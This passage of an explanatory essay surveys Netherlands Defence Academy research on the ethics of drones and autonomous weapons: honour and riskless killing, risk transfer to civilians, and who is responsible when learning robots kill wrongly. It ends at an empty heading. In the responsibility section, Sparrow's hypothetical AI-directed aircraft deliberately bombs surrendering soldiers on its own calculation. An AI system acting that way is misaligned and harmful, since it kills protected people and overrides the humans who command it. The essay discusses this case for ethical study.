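# Drones, Robots and Military Virtue: Ethics Research at the Netherlands Defence Academy

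## The academy, its ethicists and the idea of military honour

The Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) trains and educates the officers of the Dutch armed forces. All aspiring officers must study there, according to *Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA)*, an employer profile on the academic job site AcademicTransfer, and serving officers return for courses later in their careers. The academy has sites in Breda, Den Helder and The Hague. It has more than 180 years of officer training behind it, but its present form is much more recent. The Royal Military Academy in Breda, which trains officers for the army, the air force and the military police, joined in September 2005, according to the NATO Defense College's *Visit by the Royal Netherlands Military Academy to NDC* (2009). The NLDA also includes the Royal Naval College in Den Helder and the Faculty of Military Sciences, whose subjects include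 strategy, operations, defence economics, leadership and ethics, according to the academy's *Research and education* page. The faculty's ethicists teach future officers and write about their profession.

Since about 2010, some of the academy's ethicists have asked what remote and autonomous weapons do to the military profession. Peter Olsthoorn, associate professor of military leadership and ethics, has written the most on the subject. Olsthoorn came to drones from an older interest in the soldier's character, and argued in *Military Ethics and Virtues* (2010) that armed forces could gain a good deal by reading traditional virtues such as courage and loyalty less narrowly. Lambèr Royakkers, who co-wrote the work on robots, is an ethicist of technology at Eindhoven University of Technology and also listed the NLDA as an address in 2011. Royakkers studied law, mathematics and philosophy, according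 to *Robotisation should not lead to dehumanization*, a profile in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor.

Their colleagues in ethics work mostly on related questions. Désirée Verweij, who held the chair of philosophy and ethics in 2022, writes on moral judgement, responsibility and just war. Eva van Baarle earned a doctorate in 2018 with research on how ethics education can foster soldiers' moral competence. Verweij, Olsthoorn and van Baarle (2022) edited *Ethics and Military Practice*, which includes chapters on loyalty, technology and moral injury, the psychological harm that can follow when people do or witness what they believe to be wrong.

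Six texts deal directly with unmanned weapons:

- In 2011 Olsthoorn and Royakkers, in *Risks and Robots*, a paper for a conference on emerging military technologies, asked what moral problems arise when soldiers can fight without running risks.
- In 2014 the same two published *Military Robots and the Question of Responsibility*, which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists among Olsthoorn's articles. They asked who is morally responsible when a robot does what would normally count as a war crime.
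- In 2018 Royakkers and Olsthoorn, in *Lethal Military Robots*, put that question again, now with robots that learn among the cases.
- In 2019 Olsthoorn, in *Risks, Robots, and the Honorableness of the Military Profession*, asked whether soldiering loses its honour when it loses its risk.
- In 2021 Olsthoorn, in *Ethics for Drone Operators*, asked whether drone crews need new virtues, old virtues in new readings, or simply rules.
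- In 2022 Olsthoorn, in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, asked whether a profession that kills without risk becomes a less moral one.

The typical drone in these texts is an American Predator or Reaper, flown over Pakistan or Afghanistan by a crew in Nevada. War has changed since they were written. In *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij EuroISME conferentie 2026*, a speech to European military ethicists, the Dutch State Secretary for Defence, Boswijk (2026), said that drones caused around 20 per cent of casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and around 90 per cent in 2025.

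### Drones, robots and the rules of war

A drone, or unmanned system, is a vehicle with no one aboard. Drones vary in autonomy, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn sort military robots by who decides to fire. A human has to approve each use of force by a semi-autonomous robot. The Reaper is semi-autonomous because it can navigate to its destination by itself, but an operator studies the camera images and decides whether to attack. An autonomous robot selects and attacks targets by itself, within limits that people set beforehand.

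The Dutch Goalkeeper, a ship's gun for shooting down missiles, comes close to full autonomy. It engages incoming missiles by itself, following criteria that humans have installed. Olsthoorn and Royakkers give this example but admit that autonomy is a tricky test for what counts as a robot. A cruise missile also navigates and explodes without help, and a land mine needs no operator, yet people don't call either a robot. They suggest this is probably because mines and missiles perform such straightforward tasks.

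A learning robot is an autonomous robot that changes its own rules of behaviour while in use. Royakkers and Olsthoorn give the example of a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. The people who set up a Goalkeeper can say in advance what it will shoot at, but nobody can predict this with confidence for a weapon that rewrites its own rules. Some philosophers therefore fear killings for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

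Military ethicists judge such weapons using three much older ethical theories. Rule-based ethics holds that some norms bind everyone, whatever the consequences, and the usual military example is the ban on torture. Virtue ethics focuses on character, and its defenders see virtues such as courage and justice as dispositions that people acquire by practising them. Olsthoorn observes that most armed forces now regard it as the best basis for teaching ethics to the soldiers who carry out operations. Utilitarianism judges an act by its foreseeable consequences for everyone, counting each person's life and happiness equally. Most military ethicists distrust it, mainly because they expect soldiers to weigh the consequences in their own favour.

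The just war tradition, the long-running debate over when and how people may wage war, supplies the principles for conduct in battle. Discrimination forbids the intentional killing of civilians. Proportionality forbids a mission whose expected unintended civilian deaths outweigh the expected military gain. Both rest on the principle of double effect, which holds that civilian deaths may be permissible if the attackers do not intend them and they are proportionate to that gain. For example, a crew may be permitted to bomb an important enough arms depot even if it knows that the watchman's family lives next door. It may not bomb the family to frighten the watchman, however few people die.

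### Honour and conscience

None of these principles mentions honour. Olsthoorn thinks the word names something real, though it now sounds archaic outside the armed forces. On his account, honour is the value a person sets on himself together with the value others set on him. People win it by putting a higher interest before their own, in the extreme case before their own life. After Captain Francesco Schettino abandoned his passengers on the sinking *Costa Concordia* in January 2012, the chairman of a Swedish maritime officers' association said it was a matter of honour for the captain to leave last.

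Conscience, in its modern sense of an inner voice, requires more independence than honour does, since it may lead someone to defy everybody around him. Honour cannot easily do that, because it consists partly in what those people think. Olsthoorn believes that this dependence on opinion discredited honour more than eccentric customs such as duelling did. Thomas Hobbes also helped discredit it by treating it as a selfish and dangerous motive, hard to tell from vanity. Most people now hold that one should do the right thing for its own sake, and that doing it to save face is not good enough.

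The motto of the American military academy at West Point is "Duty, Honor, Country", and its honour code says that cadets will not lie, cheat or steal, or tolerate those who do. Olsthoorn places this code nearer to conscience, since the academy expects cadets to keep it because they accept it, whatever others may think of them. That seems right about lying and stealing, but less so about the duty not to tolerate offenders, because this duty makes cadets judge one another and so lose face with their peers if they break the code.

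Other writers define honour differently. Paul Robinson, whose view appears in E-International Relations' *Military Honor in the Twenty-First Century*, separates internal honour, the integrity of someone who follows his own conscience, from external honour, which is prestige and reputation. By Robinson's definition, the West Point code is about honour after all. The label matters much less than whether a soldier's good conduct needs an audience, and Olsthoorn's account of courage is largely about how audiences affect conduct.

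### Brave for fear of shame

Aristotle thought that paid soldiers who value safety above their good name fight well against weak opponents but are the first to run when the danger grows. Since professional soldiers mostly do not run, Olsthoorn reasons, something other than the wish to stay alive must motivate them. The Romans thought it was the desire for glory. The historian Sallust attributed Rome's greatness to young men competing for glory, each hoping to be the first to kill an enemy. On this view, nobody risks death from a sense of duty alone, so brave acts need witnesses and plenty of praise.

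Bernard Mandeville, the eighteenth-century author of *The Fable of the Bees*, turned this into a theory of how armies produce courage. Soldiers naturally fear death, but they also have pride, which commanders can flatter at little expense. Commanders give them uniforms and feathers, call them gentlemen, praise the bold and honour the dead. The higher a man's opinion of himself, the more he has to lose by disgrace, until he feels "as much horror against shame, as nature has given him against death". A hundred men who would each be a coward if alone and unobserved become brave together, because each dreads the others' contempt. Mandeville called the result artificial courage and did not think honour worth dying for.

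Mandeville's theory is uncomfortable because it holds both that armies cannot do without honour and that honour is entirely self-interested. Cicero also thought honour indispensable, but he considered it a social motive.

Olsthoorn thinks modern military sociology supports Mandeville. Samuel Stouffer studied American soldiers of the Second World War and, according to Olsthoorn's summary, found that just five per cent of enlisted men attributed courage to ideals. Far more cited their religion, wanting to get the war over with or their ties to the group. In a later study by the Israeli armed forces, well over forty per cent of soldiers and officers said that the most frightening aspect of battle was letting down their dependents, their comrades or their unit. Considerably fewer named death or the loss of a limb. Researchers who studied American troops in Iraq in 2003 likewise concluded that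 soldiers fought for each other and not for abstractions such as patriotism.

This supports Mandeville's claim that ideals count for little under fire, but it gives weaker support to his claim that shame is what motivates soldiers. A soldier who dreads letting a friend down may fear the friend's contempt, but he may also just want the friend to live, which has nothing to do with honour. Religion and the wish to end the war are not forms of shame either. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews made a related complaint about Olsthoorn's 2015 book *Honor in Political and Moral Philosophy*, that its case for honour as a better motive than purer moral ones rests only on the observations of philosophers such as Cicero, Hume and Adam Smith.

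Dutch politicians prefer a nobler explanation. Boswijk told the ethicists that most people who are prepared to fight feel a moral obligation to do so. He cited a recent study for which the Inspector General of the Armed Forces had soldiers, reservists and their families interviewed. One soldier said, "I fight for the good. For people." A single quotation in a speech does not outweigh Stouffer's research, but it need not contradict it. Boswijk was talking about why people serve, while Stouffer's soldiers were explaining what kept them going in combat. Someone may enlist out of duty and then hold his position because his friends are watching.

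### What honour costs

Honour can restrain soldiers as well as embolden them. Olsthoorn quotes the historian John Keegan, who thought nothing could replace it as a means of enforcing decency in battle, where there are no judges or policemen. But honour of Mandeville's kind depends on onlookers here too. A soldier alone with a prisoner has only his conscience to stop him from mistreating the prisoner, and the presence of comrades who hate the prisoner may be worse than having no onlookers.

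Olsthoorn sees several problems with relying on honour. A commander who craves fame may sacrifice other people's lives for it. Olsthoorn gives the example of Field Marshal Montgomery, who resented losing the command of Allied ground forces to Eisenhower and, in Olsthoorn's judgement, took irresponsible risks with the failed Operation Market Garden in pursuit of glory. A more general problem is that honour follows the norms of a group, so honourable conduct is moral only as far as those norms are good. The norms can also be peculiar. In *Anna Karenina*, Tolstoy describes a code under which an officer must pay a cardsharper but need not pay his tailor.

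A knight could regard an enemy knight as a member of his own honour group, the people whose good opinion mattered to him. Olsthoorn thinks that this group has since shrunk, and that for most Western soldiers in Iraq in 2003 it probably included their fellow soldiers first and their compatriots second, but not enemy fighters or local civilians. Close ties within such a group can endanger people outside it. In Somalia in 1993, Canadian airborne soldiers from a unit known for its strong loyalty tortured and murdered a teenager who had tried to enter their camp, and kept silent about it. Canada later disbanded their regiment.

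Olsthoorn cites a 2006 report by the US Mental Health Advisory Team on American troops in Iraq. In it, 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines were willing to report a unit member who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Olsthoorn suggests that the marines scored lower on both counts because the ties among them are stronger.

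That is plausible, but these percentages do not measure group ties, and the same report supports a rival explanation. Olsthoorn and Royakkers had used the report in 2011 to show that emotions affect conduct. Troops who were angry or anxious, who had seen a member of their unit become a casualty or who had handled human remains were more likely to say that they had mistreated civilians. If the marines had been through harder fighting, anger and loss might explain some of the gap. The two causes are also difficult to separate, since a death presumably affects a close-knit unit most. At Haditha in 2005, US marines shot 24 unarmed Iraqi civilians after an ambush had killed a fellow marine. They first claimed that the roadside bomb that killed him had also killed 15 of the civilians, and that eight others were insurgents who had died in a firefight.

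## Whether killing without risk is dishonourable

If honour depends on sacrifice, the crew of a Reaper seems to have little claim to it. In 2019 Olsthoorn examined this worry, which amounts to a short argument:

1. Honour requires acting against one's own interest for the sake of a higher one.
2. In war, that means accepting risk to life and limb.
3. Drone crews accept no such risk.
4. Therefore, the work of drone crews is not honourable.

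The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who dislikes it has to reject a premise or explain why the conclusion matters less than it seems to, and Olsthoorn does some of both.

Many people share the intuition behind the argument. Alexander Welsh, in a book on honour, wrote that people generally think it honourable to join in battle, but not for men who can kill "without exposing themselves to danger whatever". Olsthoorn takes this to mean that running no risk differs in kind from running a small one. Susan Sontag drew the line differently, writing in The New Yorker a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the word "cowardly" better suited those who kill from high in the sky, beyond the range of retaliation, than those willing to die in order to kill. Her view also condemns the crews of high-flying bombers, so if she was right, this kind of dishonour existed before armed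 drones.

Olsthoorn cites two journalists from Time who reported that people in Waziristan, a region of Pakistan where American drones killed many Taliban leaders, regarded the drones as dishonourable and cowardly. Baitullah Mehsud, a Taliban commander killed by a drone in August 2009, claimed that each attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. He had reason to exaggerate, and bereaved relatives may want revenge whether or not the killer took a risk.

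Olsthoorn often begins with the opposite of a drone, the Kaiten, a manned torpedo that some Japanese submarines carried in the Second World War. Its pilot had no chance of surviving, and the navy gained only a modest improvement in accuracy. If risk were the measure of honour, Kaiten pilots and suicide bombers would rank near the top. Olsthoorn thinks that calling drone pilots dishonourable because their lives are not at stake probably commits us to honouring suicide bombers, which few of us would accept.

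That conclusion is too quick, because the argument makes risk necessary for honour without making it sufficient. Someone who accepts it can also require a decent cause and decent means, which rules out murdering commuters. The Kaiten does show, more modestly, that a navy can demand the greatest possible sacrifice and gain very little from it.

### Pilots within reach

Many drone crews today do accept physical risk. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, point out that Ukrainian pilots are at near constant risk of death because they work so close to the front. Even in Afghanistan, American drone units flying from forward bases could come under mortar fire.

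Most casualties in Ukraine occur in a band about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of the front, as Myre (2026) reported in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*. Drone pilots are prime targets because, as a Ukrainian operator said in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), a pilot is much harder to replace than a drone. Russia's Rubicon unit, which Forces News puts at around 5,000 people, intercepts the operators' signals to find their positions and attack them. One brigade reportedly lost 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to Euromaidan Press' *Leader of Russia's most elite drone unit identified* (2025), though that week was presumably exceptional and the broadcaster RFE/RL, where the figure originated, gives it as an upper limit. Ukraine also hunts Rubicon's operators. Zoria (2026), in *Russia's Rubicon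 hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*, described an operation in which a Ukrainian corps, by its commander's account, used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found.

The argument therefore applies at most to crews who are far out of the enemy's reach. It also implies, oddly, that if two pilots strike similar targets with equal care, one from a cellar in Donetsk and the other from Nevada, only the first acts honourably. If the enemy then acquires a missile that can reach Nevada, the second pilot's work becomes honourable too, though nothing about the pilot has changed. A soldier's honour has always depended partly on circumstances, so it is a poor guide to what is wrong with a drone strike.

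Crews in Nevada also risk serious stress, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, as Olsthoorn mentions. Whether these risks count depends on the premise that honour in war means risking life and limb, the weakest of the three premises. Olsthoorn's definition treats death as only the extreme case, so a crew that knowingly accepts lasting psychological harm might qualify. In *Never look at the face* (Terajima, 2026), Dmytro Havinskyi, a former Ukrainian pilot, says he had a rule never to look at a Russian soldier's face before the kill, because it could stick with him. Still, an executioner may have nightmares too, and few people think this makes his work honourable. The risk of trauma defeats the argument as stated, but it does little to remove the intuition that Welsh and Sontag expressed.

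As a more direct remedy, the Pentagon planned to make drone operators eligible for military honours similar to those for pilots who had flown over Iraq and Afghanistan, The New York Times reported in January 2016. Olsthoorn finds that this sounds odd but fits a longer trend towards fighting with less risk. As evidence he cites the same article, which noted that the first seven Medals of Honor for Iraq and Afghanistan went to soldiers who had died, while all ten recipients since 2010 were alive. The medals are weak evidence, since a soldier can take a terrible risk and survive. As a modern version of Mandeville's feathers, the new honours for drone crews are more telling.

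### One more weapon

According to Olsthoorn, the dominant view in the military is that this worry is mistaken, because an armed drone differs little from artillery or a high-flying bomber, and only its use can be ethical or unethical. Some officers prefer "remotely piloted" to "unmanned", perhaps to stress how little has changed. Olsthoorn compares them to Niccolò Machiavelli, who believed that every new development in war had an ancient counterpart, and that firearms differed little from catapults. Machiavelli was wrong about firearms, which Olsthoorn considers as important for warfare as the spread of the stirrup about a thousand years earlier.

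Frans Osinga, an air commodore and a colleague at the academy, where he is professor of war studies, has defended something like the military view. In a February 2019 lecture, *Killer Robots & Just Another Weapon (?)*, Osinga (2019) put autonomous weapons at the end of a line that runs from the laser-guided bombs and automated guns of the Cold War, through satellite navigation, to the armed drones of the 2000s. One heading was "Not much new under the sun", and near the end he called autonomous weapons "just another new weapon technology". But he saw much less continuity in the politics, and warned that war without casualties would attract politicians and could lead to more frequent and casual use of force.

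The military view has some historical support. People once despised bows, catapults and firearms as weapons for cowards, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers", as Rebera and Wood recall. Armies adopted all of these weapons anyway, which shows that people get used to killing from further away but not that the original complaint was mistaken.

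A better argument is that war was never supposed to be a fair fight. During the First World War the poet Robert Graves decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. The American philosopher Michael Walzer sympathises with Graves, though he agrees that the rules of war allowed the shot. Yvonne Chiu, of the US Naval War College, thinks that soldiers who hold back in this way make a category mistake, because war tests competence and a soldier who makes himself an easy target has failed the test. Olsthoorn adds that sparing such a soldier may prolong the war and so increase its harm.

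The philosopher Robert Sparrow nonetheless finds something inherently dishonourable in killing people on a screen who cannot return fire, though he admits that the intuition is hard to explain. Rebera and Wood reply that soldiers are allowed to shoot at a routed enemy, who cannot return fire either, and that nobody gains honour by letting him regroup. The analogy is imperfect, because a routed soldier might fight his pursuers again tomorrow, whereas a man targeted by a Reaper drone will never be able to hit its crew. He might be able to hit other soldiers, though, and that seems the better reason to think the crew are allowed to shoot him.

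The same reason helps against Paul Kahn, whose objection does not depend on honour. Kahn argues that soldiers may kill one another only because each endangers the other. An army that removes all risk to itself would then lose its right to kill, even though armies try to remove risk. Kahn calls this the paradox of riskless warfare. Rebera and Wood see good grounds for rejecting the strong version of this claim, and note that other philosophers base the right to kill on the target's liability. If a fighter is liable to be attacked because he threatens a village, the safety of the person who stops him makes no difference.

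Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, goes furthest, arguing that commanders have a duty to use drones. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", a commander who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose the soldier to potentially lethal risk, unless that risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Because drones protect their crews better than any alternative, he concludes that it is wrong to order a pilot to fly over the target when a drone can do a justified job as justly as a manned aircraft.

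As Olsthoorn quotes it, the principle includes the condition that any lethal risk needs a strong countervailing reason. Without that condition, the Kaiten might satisfy the principle, since putting a man inside the torpedo gave the navy some accuracy it could not otherwise get.

Strawser's principle is easier to reconcile with honour than it looks, because it limits what commanders may order but leaves open what soldiers should be willing to do. A pilot can be ready to die for civilians while his commander rightly refuses to endanger him needlessly. If honour lies in that readiness, safe drone crews can have it, although it will be hard to tell which of them do.

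### Who pays for the safety

Strawser's conditions about justice and the state of the world matter a lot, because soldiers can also become safer at other people's expense. The sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term "risk transfer" for the way Western armed forces seek to deliver firepower without casualties of their own, which generally puts the local population at more risk. Olsthoorn gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo War, which killed about 500 civilians and no NATO personnel. About 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles were "smart". The military ethicist Martin Cook commented that the bombing would have been more precise still if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk.

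Cook's comment is stronger evidence here than the casualty figures. Five hundred civilian deaths and no NATO deaths would not by themselves prove that NATO had shifted risk onto civilians, since an air force with perfect weapons might also lose nobody. Kosovo is a case of risk transfer because NATO could have flown lower and did not. The figures do not show how many civilians flying lower would have saved.

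Another military ethicist, Timothy Challans, points out that we think it worse for police officers to kill bystanders than to let suspects escape, but do not apply the same standard to soldiers pursuing terrorists in distant wars.

Walzer thinks the principle of double effect is too lenient on soldiers, because not intending a death takes little effort. His stricter version, double intention, requires soldiers to aim only at the military target and to try to spare civilians, accepting risk to themselves if necessary. He compares soldiers' relation to civilians with that of a liner's crew to its passengers. By that standard, a pilot who stays at a safe height while people die below is somewhat like Captain Schettino, who left the Costa Concordia while passengers were still aboard.

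Olsthoorn expects most observers to conclude that drones fail Walzer's test because their crews refuse all risk. But if a low-flying manned aircraft would endanger both its pilot and the villagers more than a drone would, anyone who insists on the aircraft is accepting extra deaths "just to prove your valor", as Olsthoorn put it in 2022. He suspects that Walzer cares more about visible intentions than about the consequences for others. Walzer does write of looking for "a sign of a positive commitment" to save civilian lives, and in a later essay he treats accepting risk as the best measure of how serious that commitment is.

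Olsthoorn is right about the case, but Walzer may not disagree. Walzer's rule is that soldiers must risk their own lives if saving civilians requires it. Where the drone is safer for everybody, saving civilians does not require that risk, so the rule does not demand a manned aircraft. The rule seems sensible, but Walzer's way of checking whether soldiers follow it seems dubious.

By 2009 Walzer had reworded the rule to say that attackers must take positive measures to avoid harming civilians and must protect them "as best they can". He left out the earlier phrase about accepting costs. Olsthoorn notes the omission, which may mean that Walzer had changed his mind, or only that doing one's best already includes taking risks when nothing else will help.

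### From one strike to many

The defence of drones so far assumes that they spare civilians. In principle they should, because a drone with nobody aboard can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft and send back detailed images, and its crew is not in danger. The record in Pakistan looks much worse. Olsthoorn and Royakkers report that 60 drone attacks in the three years after January 2006 killed 14 Taliban leaders and, according to local authorities, at least 687 civilians, or more than eleven per attack. The civilian count may be inflated, and we cannot tell from it how many civilians manned aircraft would have killed in the same places.

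But in Pakistan, manned aircraft were hardly a realistic alternative to drones. Olsthoorn and Royakkers believe that without drones the campaign would have been much smaller, if it had happened at all, because Pakistan would not have allowed manned aircraft into its airspace. Drones make it easier to use force, and they cause more civilian deaths than using no force would.

Suppose that an air force plans two strikes, and that the expected number of civilian deaths per strike depends on the weapon used. Suppose also that the government approves five strikes once it has drones, because no pilot can die.

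| Weapon | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Strikes | Expected civilian deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bomber | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Low manned aircraft | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Drone, same number of strikes | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Drone, more strikes | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The drone does much better than the low aircraft or the bomber per strike, but worst over the whole campaign. It is behind the low aircraft after three strikes, level with the bomber after four and behind both after five. Checking each strike for proportionality would not reveal this, since all five might pass.

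The three extra strikes might still be justified despite the higher total, because they might prevent something worse. But anyone who defends them has to show that they were worth nine more civilian lives, which cannot be done by comparing drones with bombers. The example also raises a problem for Strawser's duty to use drones. If having drones leads a government to carry out strikes that it should not, drones may make the world worse, in which case his own condition for the duty is not met.

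This is why Olsthoorn calls it somewhat artificial to separate what a drone is from how people use it. A weapon that removes the risk encourages operations that nobody would otherwise attempt. The strength of this effect is uncertain. The claim about Pakistan is plausible, but it is only a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

### Restraint before risk

In 2019 Olsthoorn concluded that risk aversion is neither bad nor dishonourable in itself. It becomes wrong when outsiders suffer for it, since armed forces should defend these people if they want to be a force for good. For Olsthoorn, the real fault is that we care more about casualties among our compatriots than among distant strangers, which is perhaps understandable but not moral, "Or honorable, for that matter." The quotation comes from the last line of a chapter that had suggested leaving honour out of the discussion.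 Honour now concerns how soldiers treat outsiders rather than how much danger they face.

In 2022 Olsthoorn added that restraint in using violence defines soldiers more than accepting risk does. Showing restraint sometimes means accepting risk, however. An infantryman at a checkpoint who holds his fire until he is sure may be killed as a result, while a drone crew that waits usually risks only losing its target. The crew therefore has less excuse for failing to show restraint.

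The war in Ukraine has not changed this verdict. Olsthoorn wrote a chapter on just war for *Reflections on the Russia-Ukraine War* (Rothman, Peperkamp and Rietjens, 2024), a volume by scholars at the academy. The chapter does not discuss riskless killing, and it gives Walzer's rule in the 2009 wording. But one of the ways it lists to spare civilians is sending ground troops instead of aircraft, which would normally put more soldiers in danger. Evidently Olsthoorn still thinks soldiers should sometimes run risks for civilians, provided the civilians benefit.

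Olsthoorn made one concession to the critics in 2022. The military ethicist George Lucas had observed that killing by drone seems "grotesquely unfair" to many people and reminds them of the Death Star in *Star Wars*. Lucas thinks the public may be badly informed, but that its revulsion can still do more political harm than a strike does good, which may be a reason not to use drones in some circumstances. Olsthoorn agrees that this unease deserves an answer, and does not think armed forces provide one by insisting that drones are nothing new. He thinks they should use drones with restraint and explain why they use them, since people who dislike riskless killing are just as averse to the deaths of villagers and of their own soldiers.

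## Who is responsible when a military robot kills wrongly

We can expect a drone crew to show restraint and blame them if they don't, but it is harder to say whom to blame when a robot has picked the target.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn start from a test from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People are responsible only for what they had control over, which means that they acted freely and knowingly. An operator who fires under duress does not act freely. "Knowingly" covers what people ought to have known as well as what they knew, so a commander who never asks whether a robot can distinguish a rifle from a shovel cannot plead ignorance afterwards.

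### Nobody to answer for it

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that some robots would kill without leaving anyone who could fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates for answering for an autonomous robot's killings are its programmers, the officer who deployed it and the robot itself.
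3. None of them can fairly do so.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to use autonomous robots in war.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He thinks that if nobody answers for these deaths, we have treated the dead like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The first premise also has a practical justification, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit.

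The third premise needs more defence. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the robot sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the buyer has accepted the risk. More importantly, a robot that learns from experience will make choices its programmers did not predict or encourage, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer seems a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But armed forces want these robots because they choose their own targets, and the more the choice belongs to the robot, the less fair it is to blame the officer for it. Punishing the robot makes no sense unless it can suffer. If it could, we would have to care about losing it as we care about losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

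Sparrow is writing about robots that learn and revise their own aims. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too young to bear responsibility. He accepts that existing weapons are more like artillery, so his argument does not apply to the Goalkeeper.

In 2011, Olsthoorn and Royakkers accepted that the argument applied to learning robots. They wrote that blaming people for what these robots did would be unjust, and using them would be unethical, because nobody could predict or sufficiently control what the robots would do. They also worried that people learn less from mistakes for which nobody is responsible. *Military Robots and the Question of Responsibility* (2014) defended the commander's responsibility for robots that do not learn, and left learning robots aside. By 2018 Olsthoorn and Royakkers had changed their minds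 and held that the commanding officer is normally responsible for a learning robot too.

### The officer who sends it

Their case rests on command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders answer for the forces and weapons they deploy. Even when a robot is fully autonomous, somebody plans the operation, sets the limits and decides to use the machine, and commanders must take "all necessary and reasonable measures in their power" to prevent war crimes. Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote Armin Krishnan, who wrote a book on killer robots. He holds the manufacturer responsible if the robot goes beyond its specified limits, and the commander responsible for using it where its use is illegal.

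The law on this subject was written for commanders of people. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, cited in *Command Responsibility* (2021), requires commanders to ensure that their subordinates know their legal obligations and to take the necessary steps to prevent violations. Nobody can explain to a robot how prisoners must be treated, but a commander can find out how the robot behaves and refuse to send it where it might do harm.

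A more serious objection is that deploying a learning robot is likely to have some unforeseeable consequences. Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, holds that commanders need a reasonable understanding of the foreseeable consequences of deploying a robot, but that we cannot hold them responsible for unforeseeable ones.

A commander can foresee a risk without foreseeing the exact event, which weakens the objection. No commander could know that the robot would bomb these particular prisoners, but anyone who knows that it rewrites its own rules can foresee that it may do something terrible, and can keep it away from places where people might surrender. Similarly, an artillery officer can foresee that a stray shell may hit a house without knowing which one. Himmelreich (2019) also rejects the claim that commanders have too little control over the harm an autonomous weapon does to be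 responsible for it.

So the commander can be held responsible for taking the risk. That alone does not make him responsible for the massacre as if he had ordered it, and Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for the decision to kill.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, and that it would be unfair simply to hold an officer responsible for a robot's actions. But they argue that a general or a president could freely and publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. It would come with the office, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for the conduct of the officers under him. If nobody were willing to accept it, the robots would not be deployed.

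Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal works by the same mechanism as scapegoating, but they think consent makes the difference, because a scapegoat has no choice. A signature obtained by force would not count, and whoever forced it would probably be responsible for the robots instead. They reply to a cynic who expects a new volunteer after each atrocity that people learn from the punishment of their predecessors, so volunteers should become scarce. They do not endorse such weapons.

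Consent makes it fairer to punish the officer, but it does not make the officer guilty. Suppose a man agrees in writing to go to prison if his brother ever commits murder. If the brother does and the man keeps his word, the victim's family would hardly feel that the right person was in prison. The captain is a poor comparison too, since captains can train, watch and discipline their officers, and we blame them partly because they could have done this better. Agreeing in advance to take the blame works best as a deterrent, because an officer who will go to prison for a robot's crimes has a strong reason to test the robot before using it.

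Royakkers and Olsthoorn nonetheless say that such a contract can overcome the problem of unforeseeable behaviour. This fits awkwardly with their own test, which requires the officer to have control over the killing. Signing a contract, even freely, does not give the officer that control.

### The people who built it

In October 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa fired five hundred high-explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. If a weapon fails because of a defect or a programming error, it may be unjust to blame the commander, so Royakkers and Olsthoorn consider whether the designers are responsible.

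They favour legal liability, which in Western countries generally requires negligence. A manufacturer is negligent if it fails to take the reasonable care that law or morality requires. Liability has the advantage of putting the burden on the people who know the technology best and giving them a reason to be careful, without requiring governments to foresee every danger. In practice, however, designers rarely answer for military accidents caused by poor design. According to Champagne and Tonkens, this is partly because the US military certifies its equipment as fit for service, which leaves the operator solely responsible.

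The law also does not define reasonable care for an armed robot. Royakkers and Olsthoorn suggest applying the precautionary principle from environmental policy. It requires precautions when there are signs of a hazard, even if scientists cannot yet establish its nature or extent. For armed robots, this would mean assessing the dangers before armed forces introduce the robots on a large scale, and building in something like an emergency stop. Laboratory tests and small field trials would not be enough, because they do not reproduce the confusion of battle. ISO 10218, an international safety standard for industrial robots, might serve as a model.

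These proposals are sensible, but they mostly address a different problem from Sparrow's. The South African gun broke rather than deciding to kill anyone, and people have long known how to investigate broken machines. In Sparrow's example, the aircraft is working as designed when it bombs the prisoners.

A more direct reply is that designers decide how much a robot can learn. Noorman and Johnson (2014), in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, complain that writers treat a robot's autonomy as a black box. They argue that the questions about responsibility change significantly once we look at how engineers understand and build that autonomy. Marcus Schulzke, whom Royakkers and Olsthoorn also cite, adds that a learning robot can find new solutions only within the range its initial programming allows.

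This shows that the comparison with grown-up children is misleading, since parents cannot fix the limits of what a child may become. But limits that allow a robot to fire at groups of armed men may well also allow it to fire at armed men who are about to surrender. The designers would then be responsible for setting the limits too wide, provided they could have known better.

### The cubicle warrior

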